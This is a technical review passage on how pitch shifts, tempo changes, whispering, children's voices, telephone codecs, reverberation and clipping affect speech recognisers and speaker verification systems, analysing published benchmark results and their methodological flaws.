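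For Speech Robust Bench, Shah and colleagues used torchaudio's PitchShift to shift speech by a quarter of an octave to a full octave. Shifting the average man's voice up an octave gives him an f0 of 230 Hz, close to a thirteen-year-old's, but formants that fit a vocal tract of 8.5 cm, about the length of a baby's. Shifting it down an octave gives him an f0 of 58 Hz and formants that fit a vocal tract of 34 cm. Neither voice resembles a human speaker's. In a 16 kHz recording, the upward octave pushes everything above 4,000 Hz past the 8,000 Hz limit, and the downward octave leaves the upper half of the spectrum empty, as in a telephone call.

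Tai, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Filter-based Discriminative Autoencoders for Children Speech Recognition*, used SoX to raise the pitch of adult speech so that it sounded like children's. They limited the shift to 500 cents (1,200 cents make an octave) because at 600 and above the voices no longer sounded like ordinary children or adults. Three of Speech Robust Bench's four upward shifts are 600 cents or more.

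Published descriptions can be misleading too. Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, in *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges* (2024), define their pitch shift as

$$y(t)=\mathcal F^{-1}\big\{\mathcal F\{x(t)\}\cdot e^{j2\pi\Delta f t}\big\}$$

The exponential doesn't depend on the frequency variable, so it comes out of the inverse transform and multiplies the waveform. That adds $\Delta f$ hertz to every component. With $\Delta f=50$, harmonics at 115, 230 and 345 Hz move to 165, 280 and 395 Hz, which are no longer multiples of one f0. Their formula for time stretching, $y(t)=x(at)$, is resampling, which changes the pitch, although they describe it as keeping the pitch. They probably ran standard library functions and simplified the formulas for print, but anyone who implemented the printed formulas would be running a different experiment.

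### Why a high voice shows less of the vocal tract

A voiced sound has energy only at multiples of f0, so its spectrum shows the vocal tract's response only at those frequencies. A voice at 100 Hz has ten harmonics up to 1,000 Hz, the region that contains most first formants, while a voice at 300 Hz has three.

How much of this reaches a recogniser depends on the mel bands. With 80 triangular filters between 0 and 8,000 Hz, neighbouring centres are 2,840/81 = 35 mels apart. Near a frequency $f$, that distance in hertz is

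$$\Delta(f)\approx 35\cdot\frac{700+f}{1127}\approx 0.031\,(700+f)$$

| Frequency (Hz) | Distance between band centres (Hz) | Bands per harmonic, voice at 100 Hz | Bands per harmonic, voice at 300 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 2,000 | 84 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 4,000 | 146 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The base of each triangle is twice as wide as the distance between neighbouring centres. If harmonics were perfectly sharp lines, some bands below about 900 Hz would contain no harmonics for the lower voice, and some bands below about 4,100 Hz would contain none for the higher voice.

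However, a 25-millisecond frame blurs each harmonic. With the Hann window that Whisper uses, which fades each frame in and out, a steady harmonic spreads over about 80 Hz on either side. At an f0 of 100 Hz, neighbouring harmonics overlap. If they are equally strong, the level halfway between them is on average about 7 decibels below the peaks, so the bands trace a fairly continuous curve. At 300 Hz, the halfway point lies outside the main spread of both harmonics, and the level there is more than 40 decibels below the peaks unless breath or background noise fills the gap.

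If a child says a vowel with a first formant at 450 Hz and a pitch of 300 Hz, the nearest harmonics are at 300 and 600 Hz, so the spectrogram has peaks 150 Hz either side of the formant. That distance is almost as large as the 160 Hz difference between the first formants of the average man's "aw" and "ah". The relative strength of the two harmonics still gives some evidence of where the formant lies, and pitch usually changes during speech, so later frames sample the vocal tract's response at slightly different frequencies. But the recogniser has to combine several frames to locate a formant that would be clear from a single frame of a lower voice.

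Older recognisers used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which are computed by applying a cosine transform to the log-mel bands. Low-numbered coefficients describe gradual changes across the bands, such as formants, while high-numbered ones describe closely spaced ripples, such as those from harmonics. Keeping only the first 13 or so coefficients was meant to remove pitch from the network's input while preserving information about the shape of the vocal tract.

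Dropping the higher coefficients removes less of the pitch ripple as the voice gets higher. The cosine for coefficient $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles over the 2,840 mels, so a ripple that repeats every $P$ mels falls mainly near $k=5680/P$. Around 500 Hz, the harmonics of a 100 Hz voice are about 94 mels apart and fall near coefficient 60, while those of a 300 Hz voice are about 282 mels apart and fall near coefficient 20. The harmonics are evenly spaced in hertz but not in mels, so the ripple also spreads over many other coefficients, including the first 13. Tai and colleagues' recogniser used 40 coefficients, which would include most of the ripple from a child's voice. They cite earlier findings that pitch affects children's MFCCs, especially when the voice is high.

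The usual pitch shifters barely test these effects. They multiply the frequencies of harmonics and formants by the same factor, so the harmonics still sample the vocal tract's response at the same relative points. In the average man's "aw", for example, the first formant is near the fifth harmonic both before and after the shift. In natural speech, f0 differs much more between men and women than the formants do. Errors after an ordinary pitch shift mostly come from formants in unfamiliar places, frequencies lost at the edge of the band and processing artefacts. Moving the formants can also change which vowel the first two indicate, as in the earlier vowel example.

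### How much pitch shifts hurt current recognisers

Speech Robust Bench includes pitch changes in a group of 11 special effects. Six of them raise or lower pitch, speed or tempo, and the other five are bass, treble, chorus, tremolo and phaser. The table gives the increase in WER for this group, weighted by difficulty as before.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean WER, LibriSpeech (%) | Effects, LibriSpeech | Effects, TED talks |
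|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Whisper small | 244 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 5.9 | 14.8 | 19.2 |
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 8.2 | 26.1 | 29.9 |
| Canary 1B | 1,000 | 1.7 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| HuBERT large | 317 | 2.1 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 | 3.0 | 15.8 | 18.8 |

The five Whisper models were trained on the same recordings, and so on the same range of voices, but on LibriSpeech the increase for the smallest is 16 times that for the largest. Suitable training recordings are evidently not enough if the network is too small to make use of them.

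Canary has the lowest clean WER in the table but a larger increase than Whisper small, which has a quarter of its parameters. The weakness extends beyond English, with Canary showing a larger weighted increase than Whisper large-v2 on Spanish audiobooks (16.0 versus 4.0) and French ones (13.0 versus 5.6).

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects from altering 1,000 recordings drawn from several fields, including law and medicine. Pitch shifts and time stretching raised WER by about 242% in Whisper and in Meta's SeamlessM4T, which would take a WER of 10% to about 34%. White noise raised it by about 142%, though stronger noise or a milder shift could reverse that order. In wav2vec 2.0, the different alterations had similar effects on WER.

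#### Does the size of the shift matter?

Katkov and colleagues (2024) tested seven recognisers on about 13,000 Common Voice recordings in each of English, Italian and German. The table gives the WER of three of the recognisers on the unaltered recordings.

| Model | English (%) | Italian (%) | German (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer-Transducer Large | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
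| Whisper base | 26 | 37 | 30 |

Pitch shifts raised the WER of every model, and the Conformer transducer was the most resilient in English. The size of the shift made little difference. Katkov and colleagues suggest that moving the signal out of the training distribution is enough to raise the WER.

Unfamiliar pitch can hardly explain the errors caused by small shifts. Raising the average man's voice by one semitone takes it from 115 to 122 Hz, well within the ordinary range for men. If a small shift does nearly as much harm as a large one, the cause is more likely something that every shift adds, such as the blurring of sharp consonants when software stretches the sound. A simple control would be to raise the pitch and then lower it by the same amount. Any errors that remained would come from the processing.

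Tai and colleagues did find that larger pitch shifts caused more errors. Their recogniser, trained on 81 hours of adult speech and 6 hours of children's speech, had a WER of 2.96% on newspaper sentences raised by 300 cents, 3.81% at 400 cents and 5.64% at 500. On a second set of sentences, the WER was 5.88%, 6.87% and 9.27%. The two studies used different models and recordings, so their results don't strictly conflict, but pitch shifts clearly do raise the error rate of some recognisers.

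Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) later returned to the same three languages in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, with a newer version of Common Voice and confidence intervals for the error rates. Larger models were generally more robust, though changes in timing and spectrum still affected them. The models were again more stable in Italian and German than in English, which Katkov and colleagues tentatively attribute to more regular spelling. This is plausible, since a recogniser that identifies most of the sounds in an Italian word can usually spell it. But the English part of Common Voice includes speakers with accents from around the world, and an accent combined with a pitch shift may be harder to recognise than either alone. Comparing the languages on speakers with similar accents would help to separate the two explanations.

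### Faster and slower speech

Changing the tempo alters how long each sound lasts but leaves f0 and formants unchanged. Resampling to the same speed also shifts f0 and formants. Speech Robust Bench includes both at matching speeds and rates their quality automatically with DNSMOS. At half speed, the DNSMOS degradation score is 35.1 for the tempo change and 66.7 for resampling. At double speed, the scores are 58.3 and 63.7. These scores predict sound quality, not recognition errors, but they suggest that the change in pitch and formants adds a good deal of degradation at half speed and little at double speed.

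Even small changes in tempo cause errors. In the 2024 study, Katkov and colleagues found that WER rose noticeably at 0.9 and 1.1 times normal speed, although listeners find speech at these speeds completely intelligible. In all three languages, the Conformer transducer was more robust to faster speech and Whisper large-v3 to slower speech. The smaller Whisper models sometimes repeated phrases, and the inserted words raised their WER.

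Part of the difficulty with fast speech can come from the model's design. A CTC recogniser outputs at most one symbol per time step. "Please turn the kitchen light off" has 33 characters, counting spaces, and needs a blank to separate the two f's, so it takes at least 34 steps. If the sentence lasts two seconds and the encoder produces a vector every 20 milliseconds, as wav2vec 2.0's does, there are 100 steps. Double speed leaves 50, which is still enough, but triple speed leaves 33, so the model cannot output the full sentence however it is trained. With a vector every 40 milliseconds, even double speed is too fast. This is one reason many newer systems output pieces of words instead of letters.

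*PAREDA* (2026), a dataset of conversations about language-processing research, includes recordings played at 1.5 times normal speed. At that speed, the WER of OpenAI's hosted Whisper rose from about 18% to 26% on Australian speakers and from 10% to 15% on Indian speakers. The WER of CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed for verbatim transcripts, nearly quadrupled on Indian speakers, to 17%. Added noise did less harm than faster playback. The paper concludes that speaking rate is a dominant constraint, because mixing accents made little further difference once the speech was fast.

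That conclusion depends on how the recordings were sped up. The paper describes the change as increasing the speed of the audio, which could mean either a tempo change or resampling. Resampling by 1.5 would also raise the pitch and every formant by 50%, as if the average man's vocal tract were 11.3 cm long, and these shifts would then cause some of the errors. Neither operation reproduces natural fast speech, in which people shorten vowels more than consonants and run words together.

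### Speech with no pitch at all

Whispering removes f0 because the vocal folds don't vibrate. The sound source is instead a hiss that contains all frequencies, so the vocal tract shapes a continuous spectrum rather than separate harmonics. Whispered vowels should therefore be easier to read from a single frame than a child's vowels, which have sparse harmonics. But whispering removes much of the difference between "sip" and "zip", because the vocal folds normally vibrate during the "z". It also makes speech quieter and weakens the low frequencies.

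For this reason, errors on whispered speech can't be attributed to the missing pitch alone. The same is true of errors on imitated whispers. *WhispSynth* (2026), a project that generates whispered recordings, describes one existing imitation as a high-pass filter combined with white noise, and either of these could cause a recogniser to fail. More elaborate methods also fall short. Twenty listeners rated how much synthetic speech resembled whispering, giving a voice-conversion system an average of 2.18 and a strong text-to-speech system 3.40. The text-to-speech output was intelligible and natural but still perceptibly not a whisper. A cleaner test would use a program such as WORLD to replace only the buzz of the vocal folds with noise, keeping the formants, timing and loudness of an ordinary recording.

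Noise vocoding alters speech further by dividing the sound into a few broad bands, keeping the rise and fall of energy in each, and filling the bands with noise. With four bands, each replaces about 20 of a recogniser's 80 mel bands, which removes the harmonics and nearly all the formant detail. People can learn to understand sentences in this form, so much of the information about the words must survive. If a recogniser trained on such speech still failed where listeners did well, the cause would be the model's design or the amount of training.

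### Women's and children's voices

Women's voices offer a natural test of whether high pitch is a problem in itself. If it were, recognisers should make more errors on women than on men in every corpus. Shah and colleagues measured this with the logarithm of the ratio between the two error rates:

$$\text{LWERR}=\log_2\frac{\text{WER}_{\text{women}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{men}}}$$

A value of 1 means that women's WER is twice men's, and a negative value means that men's is higher. On average, the models did worse on women in LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, but worse on men in the TED talks, Common Voice and the AMI meetings. The test sets contain few people, so these differences are less informative than they look. The TED talks, for example, have ten men and six women, so one speaker who is hard to understand can change the sign. Still, the results show no consistent penalty for higher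 voices. The recognisers here mostly learned from large corpora with many speakers of both sexes, so a higher voice could still cause more errors in models trained on very few women.

Tai and colleagues found that real children's speech was harder to recognise than the pitch-shifted adult speech described above. The same recogniser had a WER of 18.82% on children aged 6 to 11 from the CMU Kids corpus, more than three times its 5.64% on the first set of adult sentences raised by 500 cents.

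That comparison is unfair to the children for two reasons. First, the recogniser's language model was trained on news text, and its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely choices for the next word) was 530 on the children's sentences and 165 on the adults'. Second, not all the shifted adults have a child's pitch. A rise of 500 cents takes the average woman's pitch from 199 to 266 Hz, close to a ten-year-old's 270 Hz, but the average man's only to 154 Hz. Raising his pitch to 270 Hz with the same tool would shorten his effective vocal tract length to 7.2 cm.

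Tai and colleagues also gave the network the speaker's pitch as an additional input, which should help if the difficulty lies in separating pitch from formants. The WER on children rose slightly, from 18.82% to 18.92%. An input with a more general summary of the speaker's voice and recording conditions reduced it to 17.73%. Pitch information did help once they also trained the network to reconstruct its input, bringing the WER to 17.45%, but these are modest gains on a large error rate.

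Accent and recording conditions can matter far more than pitch. The network with the general speaker summary had a WER of 71.21% on British children aged 4 to 14, although it had been trained on speech from American children with similar voices. One training pass over 8.4 hours of British children's speech cut this to 19.28%. Some of the improvement may come from familiar wording, because the training and test sentences in that corpus overlap heavily, but a difference in pitch could not plausibly explain the original gap.

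Tay and colleagues compared real and synthetic recordings of the same sentences. They used a text-to-speech system, Qwen3-TTS, to read transcripts of real English-speaking children in children's voices. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic recordings and 21.7% on the real ones. Since the words were identical, unusual vocabulary and grammar can't explain the 18-point difference by themselves. They report that the synthetic voices captured pitch but not the hesitations and unstable articulation of real children.

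If the synthetic voices do have a child's pitch, high pitch alone is not enough to cause most of Whisper's errors on children. It may still contribute, because synthetic speech is clean and carefully articulated, which may let a recogniser compensate for sparse harmonics that would cause errors in a mumbled or noisy recording. The judgement about pitch also comes from inspecting samples, and a voice can sound childlike without matching real children in f0 and formants.

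Results from other recognisers also suggest that pitch isn't the whole explanation. All seven systems that Tay and colleagues tested had trouble with English-speaking children, with WERs from 18.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.4% for GPT-4o Transcribe, while none exceeded 2.9% on older adults. In Chinese, however, the systems also did badly on adults. Gemini 3 Pro had a character error rate of 55.3% on children aged 3 to 5, but 62.5% on adults with regional accents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on the Chinese children also had a standard deviation of 46.1 points across ten wordings of the transcription instruction. Pitch can't have caused that variation, because the audio was the same each time.

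A more direct test would alter the real recordings instead of replacing them. Lowering the children's f0 and formants to adult values would leave their hesitations, articulation and background noise in place. The further Whisper's WER fell from 21.7% towards 3.7%, the more of the error pitch and formants would account for. Researchers who normalise pitch before recognition are in effect running part of this experiment. The test would need the same control as the adult pitch shifts, because processing artefacts could hide a real improvement.

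## Changes in bandwidth, codec, microphone and room

A recogniser may fail on an adult with an ordinary voice who speaks from the far end of a room or over a poor telephone line. The channel changes the sound that reaches the model without affecting the speaker's pitch or articulation. Software can undo some of these changes, but others remove information about which words were spoken.

### What each change does to the spectrogram

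A microphone with an uneven frequency response acts as a filter, multiplying the energy in each mel band by a roughly fixed factor that becomes an offset $c_b$ after the logarithm. If $E_x(t,b)$ is the energy of the original speech in frame $t$ and band $b$, the recorded energy $E_y(t,b)$ follows

$$\log E_y(t,b)\approx\log E_x(t,b)+c_b$$

The offset doesn't change over time, so subtracting each band's average over the recording removes most of the effect. The formula is approximate because the response can vary within a band.

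Noise adds energy to each band instead of multiplying it:

$$\log E_y(t,b)\approx\log E_x(t,b)+\log\left(1+\frac{E_n(t,b)}{E_x(t,b)}\right)$$

Here $E_n$ is the energy of the noise. After the logarithm, its effect depends on how strong the speech is relative to the noise. A band rises by only 0.04 decibels if the speech is 20 decibels stronger than the noise, and by 3 decibels if the two are equally strong. If the speech is 20 decibels weaker, the band rises by 20 decibels and is almost all noise. Noise therefore barely changes the formant peaks but fills in quiet consonants and the dips between peaks, so no fixed offset can correct both.

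Reverberation is a kind of filtering too, since the microphone receives many delayed, weakened copies of the voice. But the copies keep arriving for much longer than one 25-millisecond frame, so each sound trails into the frames after it:

$$E_y(t,b)\approx\sum_{\tau\ge0}g_b(\tau)\,E_x(t-\tau,b)$$

The weight $g_b(\tau)$ is the relative energy of the echoes that arrive $\tau$ frames late. The usual measure of how long echoes last is RT60, the time a sound takes to decay by 60 decibels. In 100 milliseconds, echoes weaken by 15 decibels if RT60 is 0.4 seconds, but by less than 4 decibels if it is 1.6 seconds. Suppose a vowel's echo starts 10 decibels below the vowel, and 100 milliseconds later the speaker says an "f" 20 decibels below the vowel. The "f" is 5 decibels stronger than the echo if RT60 is 0.4 seconds, and about 6 decibels weaker if it is 1.6 seconds.

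Moving the microphone away from the speaker weakens the direct sound relative to the echoes but, unlike making the room more echoing, doesn't change the reverberation time (RT60). Each doubling of the distance weakens the direct sound by about 6 decibels, while the echoes stay about equally strong throughout the room. The direct sound is therefore about 12 decibels weaker relative to the echoes at 16 metres than at 4 metres.

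Converting 8 kHz telephone audio to 16 kHz gives the file the right format but leaves the top 20 or so of the 80 mel bands empty. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so software puts a minimum value in those bands.

Codecs also store the remaining sound less precisely. G.711, a common codec for landline and internet calls, compresses each sample $x$ (scaled to lie between −1 and 1) before rounding it to one of 256 levels. In the version used in North America and Japan, the formula is

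$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+255|x|)}{\ln 256}$$

This makes the steps between levels small for quiet samples and large for loud ones, so the rounding noise stays about 38 decibels below the speech over a wide range of volumes. According to the noise formula above, noise this weak hardly changes the stronger bands.

GSM, the codec of early digital mobile phones, transmits about 13 kilobits a second, compared with 64 for G.711 (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025, *SVeritas*). This is only about 1.6 bits per sample. GSM predicts the signal from what came shortly before and transmits a simplified series of pulses for the part it can't predict. The resulting errors vary with the speech, unlike steady background noise.

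Clipping happens when a sound is too loud for the equipment and every value beyond a limit $c$ becomes the limit itself:

$$y=\max(-c,\min(c,x))$$

The waveform of a clipped vowel still repeats at the same f0, so the distortion changes the strength of its existing harmonics, and some of the added energy fills the dips between formants. Clipping also reduces the difference in loudness between vowels and quiet consonants.

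| Change | Trace in the log-mel spectrogram | Can software undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | A constant offset in each band | Yes, if no band falls to zero |
| Added noise | Weak bands fill up, strong ones barely move | Not exactly, because the noise is unknown |
| Reverberation | Sounds trail into later frames | In principle, given the exact response of the room |
| Band-limiting | Upper bands are empty | No |
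| Codec quantisation | Small errors at high bitrates, lost detail at low ones | No |
| Clipping | Flattened loudness, filled dips between formants | No, though samples below the limit survive |

These answers apply to each change alone, but a real call combines several, and the combination can be harder to undo. If a microphone weakens a band until the codec's rounding noise covers the speech in it, boosting the band afterwards raises the noise as much as the speech.

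### The same distortions in four languages

For WildASR, Tay and colleagues applied controlled versions of these changes to real speech. They used read sentences from the FLEURS corpus and spontaneous conversations from MagicData, both in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each distorted recording has an undistorted original with the same words and speaker, so the increase in errors is due to the distortion.

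The reverberant versions simulated rooms with an RT60 of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. The distant-speech versions kept the simulated room the same and moved the microphone to 4, 8 and 16 metres. The telephone versions were encoded with G.711 or GSM at 8 kHz, then resampled to 16 kHz. The clipping was severe and flattened the top 40% of amplitude values in each recording. Another distortion inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between stretches of speech.

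The seven systems were Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1. The table averages their results. The first row shows the error rate on the originals in percent, and the other rows show how many percentage points each distortion added. Each cell gives the figure for read speech first, then the one for conversation. English figures are word error rates, and the rest are character error rates.

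| Condition | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 / 19.9 | 7.8 / 14.6 | 5.1 / 19.7 | 5.9 / 19.5 |
| Reverberation | +5.3 / +12.0 | +5.2 / +11.1 | +10.4 / +25.5 | +9.6 / +27.0 |
| Distant microphone | +11.7 / +6.1 | +4.5 / +8.5 | +8.4 / +13.9 | +13.2 / +20.6 |
| G.711 telephone | +6.3 / +0.6 | +0.8 / +2.3 | +1.6 / +9.4 | +2.9 / +5.3 |
| GSM telephone | +1.1 / +3.0 | +1.6 / +10.4 | +5.4 / +14.1 | +2.0 / +28.0 |
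| Noise gaps | +2.5 / +67.7 | +5.4 / +10.3 | +5.0 / +118.9 | +6.8 / +121.0 |
| Clipping | +11.5 / +10.7 | +10.1 / +22.7 | +8.5 / +32.3 | +12.5 / +27.0 |

Noise gaps raise some error rates above 100% because systems insert text that nobody spoke. Among the other distortions, clipping and reverberation generally degrade recognition more than a telephone codec does, and most distortions degrade recognition of conversation more than of read speech.

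English is an exception. G.711 adds 6.3 points on read speech but only 0.6 on conversation, while GSM adds 1.1 on read speech and 3.0 on conversation. The signal models can't explain why G.711 is worse than GSM on read speech, because both codecs remove the same frequencies and G.711 keeps the rest much more accurately.

The results for individual systems, which Tay and colleagues publish for read speech, solve most of the puzzle.

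| Distortion of English read speech | Mean increase (points) | Median increase (points) | Largest increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | 5.3 | 2.3 | 24.9 (Nova 2) |
| Distant microphone | 11.7 | 2.9 | 65.0 (Nova 2) |
| G.711 telephone | 6.3 | 0.6 | 42.5 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| GSM telephone | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Clipping | 11.5 | 4.3 | 54.4 (Nova 2) |

G.711 telephone coding raised Qwen2-Audio's WER from 5.8% to 48.3%, but changed the WER of the other six systems by only −0.1 to +0.6 points. Nova 2 similarly accounts for most of the average increase from distant microphones and clipping. Because one system can dominate the average in this way, the median is a much better guide to how a typical system performs.

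Qwen2-Audio's failure is also very specific. Its WER on the GSM versions of the same sentences was only 8.8%, and G.711 slightly lowered its error rate in Chinese. In English conversation, the increases for all seven systems add up to about 4 points, so the failure can't have recurred there at full strength unless other systems improved greatly. This looks more like a fault in how the model generates text than an inability to recognise telephone speech. Tay and colleagues print one telephone example in which a long sentence about Tibetan meditation came out as a string of "[sigh]" labels, but they don't name the system.

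The effect of GSM on Korean is harder to explain. GSM adds 2.0 points to the error rate on read speech, again mostly because of Qwen2-Audio, and 28.0 points on conversation. Only averages are available for conversation. An average of 28.0 over seven systems is 196 points in total, which could come from a moderate increase in every system or an enormous number of insertions by one. The second possibility is realistic, since Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 211.7% on Korean speech mixed with English. The average therefore doesn't show that GSM adds 28 points to a typical recogniser's error rate on Korean conversation.

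G.711 and GSM both remove everything above 4,000 Hz, so comparing them roughly separates the effect of compression from that of lost bandwidth. In conversation, GSM added more errors than G.711 in all four languages, by 2.4 points in English, 4.7 in Japanese, 8.1 in Chinese and 22.7 in Korean. Coarse compression therefore seems to matter more than missing high frequencies for these recordings, unless individual systems are distorting these averages too. But Zolkepli found that narrowing the band did more harm than compression when the task was locating words in read sentences. Conversation contains more mumbled and reduced speech, which may make further loss of detail more harmful.

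Information loss is unlikely to explain most of the systems' errors overall, because the human error rate on WildASR was 4.7%, lower than even the seven systems' 5.7% average on undistorted read speech. But the human average also includes undistorted recordings, such as those of children and older adults, so listeners might do much worse on speech from 16 metres away or with 40% of its amplitude values flattened.

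### Telephone calls to a Hindi helpline

Simulated telephone lines leave out much of what makes real calls difficult to transcribe. In *Navigating the Reality Gap*, Chauhan, Solanki and colleagues (2025) used calls to rural health and farming helplines in India as the closest public substitute for clinical calls. IndicWav2Vec, a version of wav2vec 2.0 for Indian languages, had a WER of 11.60% on clean read Hindi and 41.72% on the calls.

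They then trained it on up to 103 hours of transcribed calls. The table compares retraining every weight with training only small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. In the last row, the calls arrived in batches that also included some earlier calls and some read speech. The third column adds a separate language model built for the subject matter of the calls.

| Training on calls | WER on calls (%) | WER on calls with language model (%) | WER on read speech (%) |
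|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.72 | 35.21 | 11.60 |
| All weights | 30.90 | 29.03 | 22.88 |
| Added matrices, all calls at once | 34.90 | 31.06 | 20.25 |
| Added matrices, in batches with earlier recordings | 34.11 | 30.32 | 14.27 |

The original gap between read speech and calls was 30.1 points. The best result, an error rate of 29.03%, closes 12.7 points of that gap, or 42%. In the mixed-bandwidth experiment by Yu and colleagues, training removed 93% of the added errors, but the two test sets differed only in bandwidth. The helpline calls also contain regional dialects, spontaneous speech and background noise. Playing the read Hindi through a simulated telephone line would show how much of the 30-point gap comes from the line, but the study did not include this test.

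Chauhan and colleagues found that adaptation with the added matrices levelled off at a WER of about 34%, which they attribute to the mismatch between 8 kHz calls and a model designed for 16 kHz speech. The mismatch can't fully explain this limit, because retraining all the weights reached 30.90% on the same calls. At least part of the limit must come from training only the added matrices.

They also conclude that the main mismatch is acoustic, because the language model alone left the WER at 35.21%. But the language model removed 6.5 points without any change to the acoustic model, not much less than the 7.6 points removed by training in batches, so unfamiliar wording also seems to be a substantial part of the problem.

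Training on the calls also made the model worse at its original task, transcribing read speech. Retraining all the weights almost doubled the WER on that task, from 11.60% to 22.88%. Training in batches without any earlier recordings raised the WER by 5.8 points, and mixing in earlier calls and read speech reduced that increase to 2.7 points. This loss may not matter to a clinic that only transcribes calls, but a system that handles both kinds of speech needs to avoid it.

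### When the channel looks like the speaker

To compare two recordings, a speaker verification system turns each into a vector, called an embedding, and accepts the pair as one person's speech if the vectors are similar enough. Raising the threshold for acceptance rejects more genuine speakers and accepts fewer impostors. With $s$ for the similarity score, the equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold $\theta$ where the two kinds of error are equally frequent:

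$$P(s<\theta\mid\text{same person})=P(s\ge\theta\mid\text{different people})=\text{EER}$$

A perfect system has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EER can exceed 50%, because a system's scores can be systematically wrong.

Suppose that similarity scores average 0.7 for recordings of one person and 0.3 for recordings of two people, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 gives an EER of 2.3%. But an embedding can also reflect the microphone or codec, so the average score might fall to 0.6 if one person calls from two different phones and rise to 0.4 if two strangers use the same phone. A test made up of such pairs would have an EER of 16%.

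The EER can also stay the same when a system starts making more errors. If a poor line lowers every score by 0.1, the EER stays at 2.3%, because a threshold of 0.4 now works as well as 0.5 did. But a bank that keeps its threshold at 0.5 would reject 16% of its genuine customers. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) adjusts scores to the recording conditions, so that users don't need data from each condition to choose a new threshold for it.

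#### Compression and missing high frequencies

In *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission*, Thakur, Yip and Chng (2025) passed VoxCeleb1, a corpus of celebrity speech from online videos, through several codecs. The table shows results for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker verification network, which had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.86% on the original recordings. Opus is a conventional codec for internet calls, and Encodec is a neural network trained to compress audio.

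| Bitrate (kilobits per second) | EER with Opus (%) | EER with Encodec (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| 12 | 1.44 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 6.38 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 11.61 | 4.12 |
| 1.5 | 11.75 | 10.29 |

With Opus, the EER more than quadruples when the bitrate drops from 12 to 6 kilobits a second. Thakur and colleagues explain that at low bitrates Opus discards everything above 4,000 Hz, while Encodec keeps the full range. This is plausible, but Opus also stores the lower frequencies less accurately at 6 kilobits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bandwidth. The last two Opus figures are nearly the same, perhaps because Opus isn't designed for bitrates below 6 kilobits and the encoder didn't compress much further. These tests put both recordings of each pair through the same codec, so they don't measure what happens when a customer enrols on a good microphone and later calls on a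 bad line.

In *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations*, Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues (2025) tested four speaker verification networks. They found that both downsampling and low-bitrate compression made verification worse, and concluded that the networks rely on high-frequency information. ReDimNet was the most robust of the four under changed conditions, but it also got worse in some cases.

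Two published ResNet models, both trained on recordings of the same 111,284 speakers, help separate the effect of mismatch from that of information loss. According to its model card, *voxblink2 ResNet152 8k* was trained only on 8 kHz speech, half of it passed through GSM. *voxblink2 ResNet152 16k* was trained on the original 16 kHz recordings as well as telephone versions of this kind. On the standard VoxCeleb1 test, the 8 kHz model had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.42%, compared with 1.65% for the 16 kHz model. On a harder set of pairs, the EERs were 4.32% and 2.73%, respectively.

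Even after training on narrowband speech, the 8 kHz network makes roughly 50% more errors than the 16 kHz network. In the mixed-bandwidth experiment with speech recognition, the corresponding increase in WER was only about 7%. This difference is large enough to suggest that frequencies above 4,000 Hz matter more for identifying speakers than for recognising words, even though the 16 kHz network also had more varied training audio and EER and WER aren't directly comparable. On SRE-24, an evaluation by the US standards agency NIST that includes telephone speech, the two networks were almost equal, at 7.59% and 7.53%.

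#### Noise, distance and new devices

The codec results in *SVeritas*, which suggest that codecs do little harm, are probably a mistake. ReDimNet has an EER of 4.69% on clean speech and 4.65% with each of GSM, Opus and AMR, another mobile codec. Each of the other five networks also has identical results for all three codecs, even with noise and echoes. Three such different codecs are very unlikely to give results that match to two decimal places in six networks, so either the software didn't apply them or the table repeats one set of results. Kamel and colleagues warn that code in their own benchmark can return the original audio when a codec fails, which shows how easily the first error could happen. The *SVeritas* abstract nevertheless lists compression among the conditions that cause substantial degradation.

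Its results for noise and distance are more informative. Environmental noise raised ReDimNet's EER from 4.69% to 5.95% when the noise was 25 decibels weaker than the speech, and to 25.04% when it was 5 decibels weaker. Adding the most severe room echoes to the milder noise raised the EER to 39.43%, so severe echoes can do more harm than a large increase in noise. In real meetings, ReDimNet's EER for women was 12.12% with nearby microphones and 34.96% with distant ones. Baali and colleagues found that the EER changed in the same direction in all six networks, for both women and men.

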